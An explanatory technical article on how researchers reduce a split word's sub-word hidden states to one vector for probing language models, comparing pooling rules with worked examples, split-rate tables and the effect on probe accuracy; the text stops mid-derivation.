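# Choosing sub-word pooling for word-level probing of language models

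## Why probing a word means choosing among its pieces

Probing tests what information a language model encodes about the text it processes. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict missing or upcoming text, and it represents its input as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Without changing the model, a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property of the text from these vectors, such as a verb's tense or a noun's case. If the classifier succeeds on words that were not in its training data, the vectors probably contain the property in a form that a simple procedure can read out. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023), in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, trace the method to two 2015 studies that tested older word vectors for part of speech and word form. Researchers have since used it to study syntax, meaning and translation models.

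Most of the properties that researchers probe for belong to words, but current models process pieces of words. A word split into three pieces has three vectors, while the classifier expects one. Researchers therefore have to choose a pooling rule, which is a procedure for reducing the three vectors to one. The common rules are to take the vector of the first piece, take that of the last, or average them all.

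### From text to pieces

A tokenizer cuts text into pieces before the model runs, and it can only produce pieces that are in its fixed vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, gives two reasons why whole words do not work as the entries in that vocabulary. First, Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so it is unclear what the words are. Second, the number of distinct words in a text keeps growing, slightly faster than the square root of the text's length. One corpus of 440 million running words contains about 2 million distinct ones. By comparison, the English model BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries.

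A tokenizer covers the rest by combining smaller pieces. The best-known way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington lecture slides *Tokenization* set out step by step. The algorithm first divides a text at spaces and punctuation and puts every character into the vocabulary. It then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit and adds that unit to the vocabulary, until the vocabulary reaches the designer's chosen size. Frequent words end up as single entries, and the tokenizer can spell out rare words from shorter ones. BERT uses a variant, WordPiece, which works through a new word from its beginning and always takes the longest entry that fits.

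Suppose a tokenizer's vocabulary contains *pic*, *-nick* and *-ed*, where a hyphen marks a piece that continues a word, but nothing longer that fits anywhere in *picnicked*. It then splits the sentence *They picnicked by the pool* into *they*, *pic*, *-nick*, *-ed*, *by*, *the* and *pool*, so five words become seven pieces. The cuts are based on frequency, not grammar. A linguist would divide *picnicked* into the root *picnic* (with the extra *k* required by English spelling) and the past-tense ending *-ed*. The tokenizer happens to have isolated the ending, but it has split the root in two, and with a slightly different vocabulary it might have missed the ending as well.

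### From pieces to vectors

The model first looks up a vector for each of the seven pieces in a table and adds information about the piece's position. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer replaces every vector with a new one of the same length, computed from the old vector and the vectors of other pieces. A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one piece at one layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, and each hidden state has 768 numbers. Probing studies usually count the lookup table as layer zero, so the word *picnicked*, with its three pieces, has 3 × 13 = 39 hidden states.

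Information passes between pieces through attention. For each piece, the layer scores the other pieces, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes information from those pieces in these proportions. Models differ in which pieces they allow into the mixture. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the difference as a single step. A causal model, such as GPT or Llama, sets the scores for all later pieces to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so each piece can draw only on itself and earlier pieces. A bidirectional model, such as BERT, omits this step, so each piece can draw on the whole sentence. In training, a causal model learns to predict the next piece, whereas BERT learns to fill in the 15 percent of pieces hidden in each text.

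When *picnicked* is split into three pieces, the ending *-ed* can influence the hidden state of *pic* in BERT from the first layer onwards. In a causal model it can't do so at any layer, so the hidden state of *pic* would be the same if the sentence had continued with another word whose first piece is *pic*. In such a model, only the last piece of a word can take all the others into account. Bidirectional attention lets every piece draw on the others, but it does not guarantee that the model does so, or that all three pieces of *picnicked* end up with the same information about the word.

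### From vectors to a label

Acs and colleagues define a probing task by a language, a word class and a feature, such as the tense of English verbs. Each example consists of a sentence, a target word from it and the correct label. They took the labels from treebanks, which are collections of sentences in which linguists have annotated every word. Each task has 2,000 examples for training and 200 each for development and testing. No target word appears in more than one of these sets, so a probe can't score well by memorizing that *picnicked* went with "past".

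The simplest probe is linear. Let *h* be the vector for the target word. The probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where *W* is a table of weights with one row per label, *b* holds one offset per label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two possible tenses and 768 numbers in *h*, the probe has 1,538 adjustable numbers, against some 110 million in BERT. Training changes *W* and *b* so that the correct label becomes more probable, and leaves the model frozen. At test time the probe picks the label with the highest probability, and its accuracy is the share of test words it labels correctly. For *picnicked* the correct output is "past".

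In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) ran linear probes on seventeen English tasks. They kept the probes weak so that a good score would reflect what is easy to extract from the vectors rather than what a powerful classifier could learn on its own. Even a weak probe can memorise some of its training words, and control tasks with random labels measure how much. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each layer. Plotting the scores by layer gives a layer curve, which researchers interpret as showing where in the model a kind of information is easiest to find. For part of speech in English web text, the curve for the smaller BERT rises from 86.77 at layer 0 to a peak of 95.21 at layer 8, then falls to 93.86 at layer 12.

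A poor score is harder to interpret than a good one. Liu and colleagues point out that either the vector lacks the information or the probe is too weak to extract it, and they showed that the second can happen. When detecting grammatical errors with vectors from a model called ELMo, a linear probe scored 29.37, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units scored 47.45. If a word is split, the information may also be easy to extract but in the hidden state of a piece that the researcher did not pass to the probe.

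This is because *h* in the formula above is one vector. The treebank has one tense label for the whole word *picnicked*, but the model has three hidden states, one each for *pic*, *-nick* and *-ed*. This mismatch did not arise in earlier probing, because older methods such as GloVe stored one vector for each word in their vocabulary, and ELMo, which appeared in the same year as BERT, builds one vector per word from its characters. With BERT, researchers had to choose how to get one vector from a word's pieces, and for some time they followed convention.

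### The early conventions

Devlin and colleagues gave their classifier the hidden state of each word's first piece to show that BERT could find named entities (people, places, organisations) in news text. They were building a tagger to perform well, not a probe. In the main version, they trained BERT together with the classifier, and such training can teach a model to gather the information useful for tagging in whichever piece the classifier reads. They also tried a version with BERT frozen, but they put a two-layer recurrent network between the vectors and the classifier, which made it far more complex than a probe. They didn't compare the first piece with any alternative. Their choice therefore gives little support for using the first piece to probe frozen vectors.

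Liu and colleagues represented each word by the vector of its last piece, a choice they state in one sentence of an appendix without giving a reason. They did this for both BERT and the first GPT. The choice is clearly justified for GPT, a causal model, because only the last piece can reflect the whole word. That justification does not apply to BERT, where every piece can reflect the whole word. The choice is also part of their comparison between models, which used ELMo's vector for the whole word and BERT's vector for the last piece.

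Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, also used the last piece, citing as precedent Liu and colleagues and their own earlier work on translation models. They treated each of the 9,984 numbers that BERT computes for a piece (13 layers of 768) as a separate neuron, and used the weights of a linear probe to rank the neurons by their importance for a task such as part-of-speech tagging. For every split word, the values used for this ranking came from the last piece.

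Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, averaged the pieces of each word. Their probe learns a linear transformation after which the squared distance between two words' vectors approximates the number of steps between those words in the sentence's parse tree. It predicts distances rather than labels, but it also requires one vector per word. Hewitt and Manning say in a footnote that, because they averaged the pieces, their result is a lower bound on BERT's performance. Theirs is the only one of these four papers to comment on how the choice might lower measured performance.

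The remark is fair, but it supports some of the paper's conclusions better than others. Hewitt and Manning concluded that BERT represents parse trees better than ELMo does, and this holds even if averaging lowered BERT's scores, since BERT still scored higher. They also compared BERT's layers with one another. A lower bound doesn't help much with that comparison, because averaging may lower the score a lot at one layer and hardly at all at another, so the best layer under one pooling rule may not be the best under a different one.

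Other early work was just as divided. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) lists a 2019 dependency parser that used the first piece and a constituency parser from the same year that used the last. Both teams had tried several rules and reported no difference. By the end of that year, researchers were using the first piece, the last piece and the average, sometimes on the same material. Liu and colleagues probed the same two English BERT models for syntax as Hewitt and Manning, on the same collection of parsed newspaper text, but the two teams gave their probes different vectors for every split word. Where their findings differ, the cause could be the task, the probe or the pooling rule, and readers cannot separate these causes using the published numbers alone.

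### What depends on the choice

The first question is how much accuracy changes when only the pooling rule changes. For a word in one piece, the first piece, the last piece and the average are the same vector, so any effect has to start with the split words. The effect could be negligible, as the parsing teams reported, or large for some properties and small for others. In *picnicked*, the last piece marks the past tense, so using the first piece depends on the model having carried that information back to it. In a named entity, the most informative piece may instead come first.

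The size of a pooling rule's effect on accuracy does not show whether the rule also changes a study's conclusions. A poor rule that took five points off every score would leave every ranking and the shape of a layer curve unchanged, but an uneven loss could alter both. If the first piece of a word needs several layers of attention before it reflects the ending, a probe on first pieces will place tense deeper in the model than a probe on last pieces would, and the difference will be due more to the rule than to where the model encodes tense. Comparisons between languages run a similar risk, because a tokenizer splits far more words in some languages than in others, and a bad rule affects the split words. Comparisons between features do too, because a rule that always takes the last piece could favour whatever a language marks with endings. Ács and colleagues warn that the pooling rule can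 significantly affect the conclusions of a probing experiment, and that a study across several languages is weaker if it rests on a single rule.

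## Matching words to their pieces and counting the splits

Before applying a pooling rule, a researcher needs to know which pieces belong to each annotated word. Treebanks and tokenizers divide text independently, so the researcher has to match the two divisions. A mistake at this step is easy to miss because the probe still receives one vector per word and produces an accuracy score, but the piece used as a word's first or last may be the wrong one.

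### Finding the pieces of a word

Tokenizers mark word boundaries in their output. BERT puts ## in front of every piece that continues a word, so *picnicked* becomes *pic*, *##nick* and *##ed*. XLM-RoBERTa, a bidirectional model trained on web text in 100 languages, puts a low block character (▁) in front of the piece that begins a word. Acs and colleagues point out that both marks almost never appear in natural text, so the original words are easy to recover.

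BERT also adds a special marker at the start and end of its input. Counting from zero, *They picnicked by the pool* has the opening marker at position 0, *they* at 1, the pieces of *picnicked* at 2, 3 and 4, the other three words at 5, 6 and 7, and the closing marker at 8. The words' first pieces are therefore at positions 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, and their last pieces at 1, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A script that ignores the opening marker reads every vector one position too early. Under the first-piece rule, it would give the probe the vector for *they* with the label "past".

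The ## marks follow the tokenizer's word boundaries, which may differ from the treebank's. English treebanks usually annotate the possessive *'s* as a separate word from its noun. BERT's tokenizer splits text at punctuation, so it turns *'s* into an apostrophe and an *s*, neither of which has a ## mark. A script that rebuilds words from the marks would find two unsplit words where the treebank has one word split in two. Every later word in the sentence would then get its neighbour's label.

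It is safer to give the tokenizer the treebank's own list of words and have it return, for each piece, the index of the word it came from. Hugging Face's *Token classification*, a guide to training taggers with a widely used library, does this. It then gives the special markers, and every piece after a word's first, a label that training ignores. The first-piece convention that Devlin and colleagues used in 2018 is therefore still part of a standard recipe. The convention suits the guide, which trains the model and classifier together, but anyone who copies the code to probe a frozen model adopts it without having considered it.

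The same code shortens sentences that exceed the model's maximum length. A target word that is cut off has no pieces, so a probing script has to drop that example or shorten the sentence differently. Some tokenizers also use a single "unknown" piece for text they cannot build from their vocabulary, as an example in TensorFlow's *BERT Preprocessing with TF Text* shows. A word replaced by this piece counts as unsplit, although the piece contains none of its spelling.

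Outside treebanks, punctuation is often attached to words. Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026), in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, matched recordings of a reader's brain activity to Llama 3.1's hidden states for the words on the screen. The last word of a sentence appeared with its full stop, as in *corkscrew.*, so they stripped the punctuation to find the core word. Llama's tokenizer splits that word into *Ġc*, *orks* and *crew*, where Ġ stands for the preceding space, and they used the hidden state of *crew*. Without this step, the last-piece rule would normally have selected the full stop. An opening quotation mark causes the same problem for the first-piece rule.

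### Word by word or whole sentences

Ács and colleagues ran the tokenizer on each treebank word separately. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, a study of how 25 models encode grammar and word identity, Li and Subramani (2025) gave the models complete sentences and took the vectors at the target word's position. The two procedures should give much the same pieces for English BERT, because its tokenizer already divides text at spaces and punctuation. They can differ for a tokenizer such as Llama's, whose vocabulary may contain a word together with the preceding space but not the bare word. A script that passes in the bare word can then get more pieces than the word would have in running text.

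The procedure matters even more in Chinese and Japanese. Because their text has no spaces between words, a vocabulary learned from it will have few entries that join a start mark to a Chinese or Japanese character. When XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer receives words one at a time, it still puts the mark in front of each one, and the mark often becomes a separate piece. Ács and colleagues found a standalone mark before 86.6 percent of Chinese words and 92.9 percent of Japanese words, compared with 0.8 percent in English.

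For most words in these two languages, then, XLM-RoBERTa's first piece is an empty marker. At layer 0, its vector is the same for every word apart from position information, so it contains nothing about the word's form. In later layers, attention can bring in information from the pieces that follow, and a first-piece probe measures how much of that information has reached the marker. The marker also affects averaging, but not last-piece pooling. If a word consists of a marker and one real piece, half of its average comes from the marker.

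The marks also inflate the count of split words. Ács and colleagues report that XLM-RoBERTa splits 88.5 percent of Chinese words into two or more pieces, with an average of 2.13 pieces per word. Without the marks, the average is about 1.26. Each split word adds at least one extra piece, so at most 26 percent of the Chinese words are split when the marks aren't counted. The same calculation for Japanese reduces the share from 94.6 percent to at most 32 percent.

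A simple remedy is to leave the standalone mark in the model's input but remove it from the word's list of pieces before pooling. Tokenizing whole sentences would also avoid most of the marks and make the input more like the model's training text. However, a piece could then cross the boundary between two annotated words, and it would be unclear which word should get its vector.

### How many words are split

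Ács and colleagues counted splits in treebanks for nine languages, using XLM-RoBERTa and mBERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. XLM-RoBERTa's vocabulary has about 250,000 entries, and mBERT's has about 118,000.

| Language | Pieces per word, mBERT | Split rate, mBERT (%) | Split rate, XLM-RoBERTa (%) | Standalone start mark, XLM-RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.25 | 14.3 | 16.9 | 0.8 |
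| French | 1.34 | 22.4 | 28.7 | 2.1 |
| German | 1.64 | 30.6 | 29.7 | 1.3 |
| Japanese | 1.60 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 92.9 |
| Arabic | 1.95 | 48.9 | 35.0 | 3.4 |
| Czech | 2.04 | 53.0 | 45.2 | 1.6 |
| Chinese | 1.58 | 53.5 | 88.5 | 86.6 |
| Finnish | 2.32 | 67.3 | 53.0 | 2.3 |
| Korean | 2.44 | 75.7 | 67.3 | 9.0 |

They suggest that English has so few splits partly because of the language itself and partly because it is overrepresented in the training data and the vocabulary. The figures also give the average number of pieces in a split word, which is 1 + (*f* − 1)/*s*, where *f* is the average number of pieces per word and *s* is the split rate. This is about 2.7 in English, 3.1 in German, 3.0 in Finnish and 2.9 in Korean. These languages differ much more in how many words mBERT splits than in how many pieces a split word has.

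mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa also split words in different places. Of the 2,800 test words in the study's morphology tasks, they tokenized only 58 identically, and 51 of those were not split at all. The first piece matched for 45.5 percent of the words and the last for 44.7 percent. For most of these words, comparing the two models under the first-piece rule therefore means comparing vectors for different strings.

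For newer models, researchers usually publish fertility, the average number of pieces per word. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) measured it on Wikipedia text for nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemma 4. Finnish words are still split into more pieces than English words. English has about 1.4 pieces per word with almost every model, while Finnish is in a group of languages with 2.6 to 3.1.

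Fertility doesn't determine the split rate. Ten words with a fertility of 1.5 could be five whole words and five in two pieces, a split rate of 50 percent, or nine whole words and one in six pieces, a split rate of 10 percent. Hakimov and colleagues take a fertility of about 3.0 in Maltese to mean that every word is split into three pieces, but half the words could be whole and the other half in five pieces. Nayeem, Alqahtani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fertility*, object to the measure for a similar reason and propose reporting the percentage of words that stay whole. They calculate this percentage from a list of 1,000 common words, counting each word once, so it isn't interchangeable with a percentage calculated from running text, where a word counts every time it occurs.

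Li and Subramani report split rates for English nouns, verbs and adjectives of 6.95 percent for BERT, 16.55 for Gemma 2, 35.85 for Llama 3.1 and 35.9 for Qwen2.5. The Llama figure looks too high for ordinary text. Nayeem and colleagues measured a fertility of 1.23 tokens per word for Llama 3.1 on English news, which means that at most 23 percent of those words were split. Leaving out short function words would raise Llama's rate, but it would also raise BERT's, and Llama's vocabulary is more than four times the size of BERT's. A more likely explanation is that the count used words without the preceding space. Capital letters may also contribute, because the BERT models in the study convert text to lower case.

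Capitalization can considerably affect how words are split. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) reports that lowercasing Nepali text written in Latin letters reduced fertility by 12.7 to 14.4 percent, nearly as much as the spread between the four tokenizers it compares. Even after lowercasing, Gemma 2's tokenizer split 69.1 percent of running words, and the others split between 77.6 and 81.0 percent. Published split rates are therefore only a rough guide, so researchers should count the splits in their own data, tokenized exactly as the model will receive it.

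### From split words to overall accuracy

Because the first piece, last piece, average, sum and maximum coincide for unsplit words, the split rate limits how much switching between these rules can alter a probe's overall score. Let *s* be the split rate in the test set. A probe's overall accuracy is then

$$A = s\,A_{\text{split}} + (1-s)\,A_{\text{unsplit}}$$

where the two terms on the right contain its accuracy on split and unsplit words. If two rules do equally well on unsplit words, the second term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, leaving

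$$\Delta A \approx s\,\Delta A_{\text{split}}$$

The overall accuracy gap between two pooling rules is roughly the split rate times their gap on split words. With mBERT's split rates, a 20-point gap on split words becomes an overall gap of 2.9 points in English, 6.1 in German, 13.5 in Finnish and 15.1 in Korean. A researcher who tested only English could find a three-point difference and conclude that the pooling rule matters little, even though the worse rule gets an additional 20% of split words wrong.

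Dividing the overall gap between two pooling methods by the split rate gives an estimate of the gap on split words. In Ács and colleagues' part-of-speech results for mBERT, the last piece beats the first by 0.2 points in English, 0.5 in German and 0.7 in Czech, which works out to about 1.4, 1.6 and 1.3 points on split words. The scores are rounded to one decimal, so the English estimate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1. Still, the larger overall gap in Czech may simply reflect the larger number of split words. Split rates don't explain all the differences between languages, since the gap is 8.8 points in Korean but only 0.1 in Finnish, although mBERT splits most words in both.

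Dividing the overall accuracy gap between two pooling methods by the split rate only approximates the gap on split words, because researchers train a separate probe for each method. Both probes receive the same vectors for unsplit words, but each fits one set of weights to split and unsplit words together. Poor vectors for split words can therefore distort the weights and lower accuracy on unsplit words too. The calculation then overstates the gap on split words, which is a reason to score the two groups separately. It also does not apply to pooling methods that pass even a single piece through their own trained network, such as the small recurrent network that Ács and colleagues tested.

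The split rate in the formula must come from the probe's test set, because it can differ greatly from the rate in running text. In Ács and colleagues' morphology tests, mBERT's tokenizer left only 4.0 percent of the target words unsplit, and XLM-RoBERTa's left 5.5 percent. Of the 2,800 target words, 200 were English verbs. Even if all of mBERT's unsplit words had been English, about 44 percent of these verbs would have been split, three times the rate in the English treebank.

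The larger 2023 study has the same imbalance. Acs and colleagues found that mBERT splits target words into 3.1 pieces on average, compared with 1.9 for all words in their data. For XLM-RoBERTa, the averages are 2.6 and 1.7. They attribute this to grammatical endings, which make words longer, and to longer words tending to have more grammatical labels. The sampling probably adds to the imbalance, because the training, development and test sets share no target words. A common word, which is likely to be a single piece, can therefore be a target in only one of them.

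If two pooling rules differ by 20 points on split words, their overall scores will differ by 19.2 points in a test set where 4 percent of the words are unsplit, but by only 2.9 points in running English text. So if a pooling rule seems to matter far more for a morphology probe than for a part-of-speech tagger, that could be because of the grammar or just because the morphology test has more split words, and you can't tell which from the overall scores.

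## The pooling rules and what each does to the vectors

Let $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_k$ be the hidden states, in order, of a word's $k$ pieces at one layer, and let $h$ be the single vector the probe receives. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose *pic* has the hidden state (1, 0), *-nick* has (0, 2) and *-ed* has (2, 1).

Most of the rules below are among the nine that Ács and colleagues compared. The others come from research on events, word similarity and phrases. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) addresses the same choice for whole passages, comparing 19 ways of reducing a passage to one vector.

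### Selecting pieces by position

First-piece pooling sets $h = u_1$, which gives (1, 0) for *picnicked*. Last-piece pooling sets $h = u_k$, which gives (2, 1). Each rule discards the remaining vectors, so it relies on one end of the word having all the information the probe needs, either because the relevant letters are there or because attention has moved the information there.

How reasonable it is to use one piece to represent a word depends on the language and the property. Agarwal, Fincke and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection*, give an example from the task of finding words that report events. XLM-RoBERTa splits the English word *attacked* into *attack* and *-ed*, and the first piece has the meaning. It splits the Arabic word *whAjm*, "and he attacked", into *w* ("and") and *hAjm* ("he attacked"), so the first-piece rule selects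 the conjunction. Li and Subramani used the last piece because earlier research had found the whole word's meaning there.

The last piece of a word also doesn't always match a grammatical ending. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) show a tokenizer splitting *pineapples* into *pinea* and *pples*. The last piece contains the plural *-s*, but also most of *apple*.

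Ács and colleagues also tried a weighted combination of the two ends:

$$h = w\,u_1 + (1-w)\,u_k$$

The weight $w$ is learned along with the probe and is the same for every word in the task. With $w = 0.25$, *picnicked* becomes (1.75, 0.75). Only the first and last sub-words are combined, so *-nick* has no effect at any value of $w$. The rule assumes that these two sub-words hold the information and that the same weighting suits every word.

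Another option is to place the last two vectors end to end:

$$h = [u_{k-1}; u_k]$$

For *picnicked*, concatenating the vectors of the last two pieces gives (0, 2, 2, 1). The assumption is that the information is near the end of the word but perhaps not all in the last piece. Concatenation leaves both vectors intact, but it doubles the length of $h$ and so enlarges the probe. With BERT's 768 numbers per piece, a linear probe for two labels needs 3,074 adjustable numbers instead of 1,538. The larger probe can weight the same coordinate differently in each piece. It could also set the weights for $u_{k-1}$ to zero and behave exactly like a last-piece probe. A higher score than last-piece pooling may therefore come from the extra piece or from the extra weights.

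An unsplit word has only one vector for the two places, so the researcher has to repeat it or fill the other place with zeros. Zeros also let the probe distinguish unsplit words from split ones.

*A Cross-Task Analysis of Text Span Representations* (Toshniwal, Shi and colleagues, 2020) instead concatenates the first and last vectors, which would give (1, 0, 2, 1). It also tests concatenating their sum and difference, here (3, 1, 1, 1). A linear probe can produce the same scores from either version, because adding and subtracting the two halves of the second gives twice the original vectors.

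### Sum, mean and max

Three rules use every piece and have nothing to train. They work on one coordinate at a time:

$$h_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j \qquad h_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j \qquad h_{\text{max},i} = \max_j u_{j,i}$$

Here $u_{j,i}$ is the $i$-th number in the vector of piece $j$. For *picnicked*, the sum is (3, 3), the mean is (1, 1) and the max is (2, 2).

Taking the mean treats every piece as equally informative. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), a study of how language models and people group concepts, uses it so that all pieces contribute equally. Summing also gives the pieces equal weight, but it is based on the assumption that their contributions accumulate, so a word with more pieces should have a larger vector.

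Both rules assume that adding the vectors of a word's pieces can produce the word's vector. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested this on 3,432 English words. Each word was a single entry in the vocabulary of each of the six models, but could also be spelled with two shorter entries, such as *li* and *mit* for *limit*. They ran the whole word and the two pieces through the model separately and combined the vectors of the pieces. They used 2,745 of the words to learn the rotation that best aligned the combined vectors with the whole-word vectors. For the remaining 687, they checked whether the whole-word vector closest to the rotated combined vector belonged to the right word.

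Addition beat multiplication and absolute difference in every model and at every layer, but how well it worked varied a great deal. The match was close throughout Gemma 2. In Llama 3, it was moderate at layer zero and almost disappeared in later layers. When Llama processed the two pieces together, as it would in running text, the match became strong in the middle layers.

These results apply equally to the mean, because every word had two pieces and halving all the sums changes neither the rotation nor the similarity measure. But they only partly support pooling by addition. A probe applies the same weights to split and unsplit words without first rotating one set of vectors to match the other, so the vectors could match well in this test and still suit different probes.

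Taking the max makes sense if a large value in any piece is a sign of the property. The max can combine coordinates from different pieces into a vector that no piece has. In (2, 2), for example, the first number comes from *-ed* and the second from *-nick*. The max also ignores strongly negative values. If a coordinate is −5 in one piece and 0 in the other two, the max is 0.

Max pooling depends on how the model happens to represent its numbers. If a coordinate had the opposite sign, a linear probe on the mean could reverse one weight and produce the same scores, but the max would select what had been the minimum. Toshniwal and colleagues pass the vectors through a trained linear layer with 256 outputs before taking the max, so training can produce coordinates in which large values are informative. Ács and colleagues take the max of the hidden states directly. Applying such a layer before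 or after pooling gives the same result for the mean but not for the max, so results from one version of max pooling may not carry over to the other.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) examines what sum, mean and max can preserve when a network combines the vectors of neighbouring points in a graph. A sum can preserve which vectors went in and how many times each occurred. A mean preserves only their proportions, so it cannot distinguish *a, b* from *a, b, a, b*. A max ignores repetition, so it cannot distinguish *a, b* from *a, b, b*.

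The result for the sum requires a suitable function to transform the vectors before they are added, so it is not guaranteed to hold for raw hidden states. For example, a single piece with the vector (3, 3) would have the same sum as the three pieces of *picnicked*. A word also rarely contains the same vector twice, because two copies of a piece have different positions and usually different hidden states.

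### Weighting by frequency or length

The mean is one case of a weighted average,

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j u_j$$

in which the weights $a_j$ add up to one. The mean sets them all to $1/k$. Other rules give more weight to pieces that are likely to be informative.

Agarwal and colleagues base the weights on frequency. Their rule assumes that rare pieces contain more information than common ones. It uses inverse document frequency (IDF), which they calculate for a piece $t$ as

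$$\mathrm{idf}(t) = \log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

where $N$ is the number of words in a corpus and $n_t$ is the number that contain $t$. A softmax over the pieces of the word converts these values into weights. With natural logarithms, the softmax undoes the logarithm and $N$ cancels, so each weight is proportional to $1/n_t$. A piece that occurs in ten times as many words gets a tenth of the weight.

If *pic* occurs in 250 words of the corpus, *-nick* in 200 and *-ed* in 1,000, the weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and *picnicked* becomes (0.6, 1.1). The rule suits event detection, where the stem usually matters more than the ending. It suits a tense probe poorly, because it gives the least weight to the piece that marks the past. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that which information is useful depends on the task. They also list as drawbacks that the weights vary with the corpus and that a piece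 missing from the corpus needs a default value.

Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, test two simpler, length-based rules, on the intuition that longer pieces reveal more about a word's meaning. The first weights each piece's vector by the piece's share of the word's letters. The pieces of *picnicked* have three, four and two letters, so their weights are 3/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and the pooled vector is about (0.78, 1.11). The second rule keeps only the longest piece's vector.

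Choosing the longest piece works for *hitchhiking*, which BERT splits into *hitch*, *-hi* and *-king*. But in *picnicked* the longest piece is *-nick*, which is neither the root nor the ending, and the rule gives (0, 2). When *pineapples* is split into *pinea* and *pples*, both pieces have five letters, so a researcher also needs a way to break ties.

### Learning the weights

Attention pooling learns from the training examples which pieces to favour. A small scoring function assigns each piece a number $\alpha_j$, and a softmax turns these into weights:

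$$a_j = \frac{\exp(\alpha_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\exp(\alpha_i)}$$

If *pic* and *-nick* score 0 and *-ed* scores 2.08, the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and *picnicked* becomes (1.7, 1.0). This attention is part of the probe and is separate from the attention inside the language model.

Attention pooling scores each piece separately, so it assumes that a piece's own hidden state shows how informative the piece is, but it makes no assumption about which position is informative. Because the weights are positive and add up to one, attention can favour a piece or nearly ignore it, but it can't subtract one piece from another. It also applies the same weight to all of a piece's coordinates, whereas max pooling can take different coordinates from different pieces.

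The scoring function differs between studies. Agarwal and colleagues multiply the hidden state by one trained vector, $\alpha_j = v \cdot u_j$. Ács and colleagues use a network with a hidden layer of 50 units, which can learn more complicated scoring rules. Toshniwal and colleagues also use a single vector but start it at zero, so every piece initially has the same score and attention starts as the mean. When they kept this vector fixed, the results were similar to averaging.

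Tenney and colleagues use attention in edge probing, which tests for properties of words and phrases and for relations between them. They first reduce each vector to 256 numbers with a trained linear layer:

$$e_j = A u_j + c, \qquad \alpha_j = v \cdot e_j, \qquad h = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j e_j$$

The vector $h$ then goes to a classifier with a hidden layer. For tasks that involve two phrases, such as a verb and its object, each phrase has its own linear layer, so the probe can extract different information from each.

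Tenney and colleagues took the attention step from *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017), which describes a system for deciding which phrases in a document refer to the same thing. Lee and colleagues wanted the attention weights to pick out the main word of a phrase without a parser. Their system computed these weights from vectors that reflected the context, but used them to average the underlying word vectors. It then combined the result with the context vectors of the phrase's first and last words. Tenney and colleagues kept the attention but not the vectors at the two ends.

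Edge probing pools all of a phrase's pieces in one step, without first building a vector for each word, so before the pooling weights are trained, a word split into three pieces counts three times as much as a word in one piece. A plain average over the phrase's pieces has the same bias but no trainable weights that could correct it.

The most flexible rule that Ács and colleagues tested is a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of small recurrent networks. One reads the pieces from left to right and the other from right to left, each updating an internal state as it goes:

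$$\overrightarrow{s}_j = \mathrm{LSTM}(u_j, \overrightarrow{s}_{j-1}), \qquad \overleftarrow{s}_j = \mathrm{LSTM}(u_j, \overleftarrow{s}_{j+1}), \qquad h = [\overrightarrow{s}_k; \overleftarrow{s}_1]$$

Each network's final state has 50 numbers, so the classifier receives 100 instead of 768. How the LSTM combines the three vectors of *picnicked* depends entirely on its trained weights. The order of the pieces affects the result, whereas the sum, mean, max and attention give the same $h$ in any order. The LSTM assumes very little about where the information is, but it needs enough examples to learn where it is, and its many parameters make overfitting more likely.

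### The score of a linear probe

A linear probe for two labels can make its decision from a single score, $w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is now a vector of weights and $b$ an offset. Suppose the weights are (1, −1), the offset is zero and a positive score means "past". The three pieces of *picnicked* then score 1, −2 and 1 on their own. The pooled vectors score as follows:

| Rule | Vector for *picnicked* | Score |
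|---|---|---|
| First piece | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Last piece | (2, 1) | 1 |
| First plus last, weight 0.25 on first | (1.75, 0.75) | 1 |
| Attention | (1.7, 1.0) | 0.7 |
| Mean | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Sum | (3, 3) | 0 |
| Max | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Length-weighted mean | (0.78, 1.11) | −0.33 |
| IDF-weighted mean | (0.6, 1.1) | −0.5 |
| Longest piece | (0, 2) | −2 |

In practice, a researcher trains a separate probe for each rule, so the probe's weights would adapt to that rule. The table uses the same weights for every rule to isolate the effect of pooling.

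The mean scores zero because of an identity that holds for every linear probe:

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j\right) + b = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(w \cdot u_j + b\right)$$

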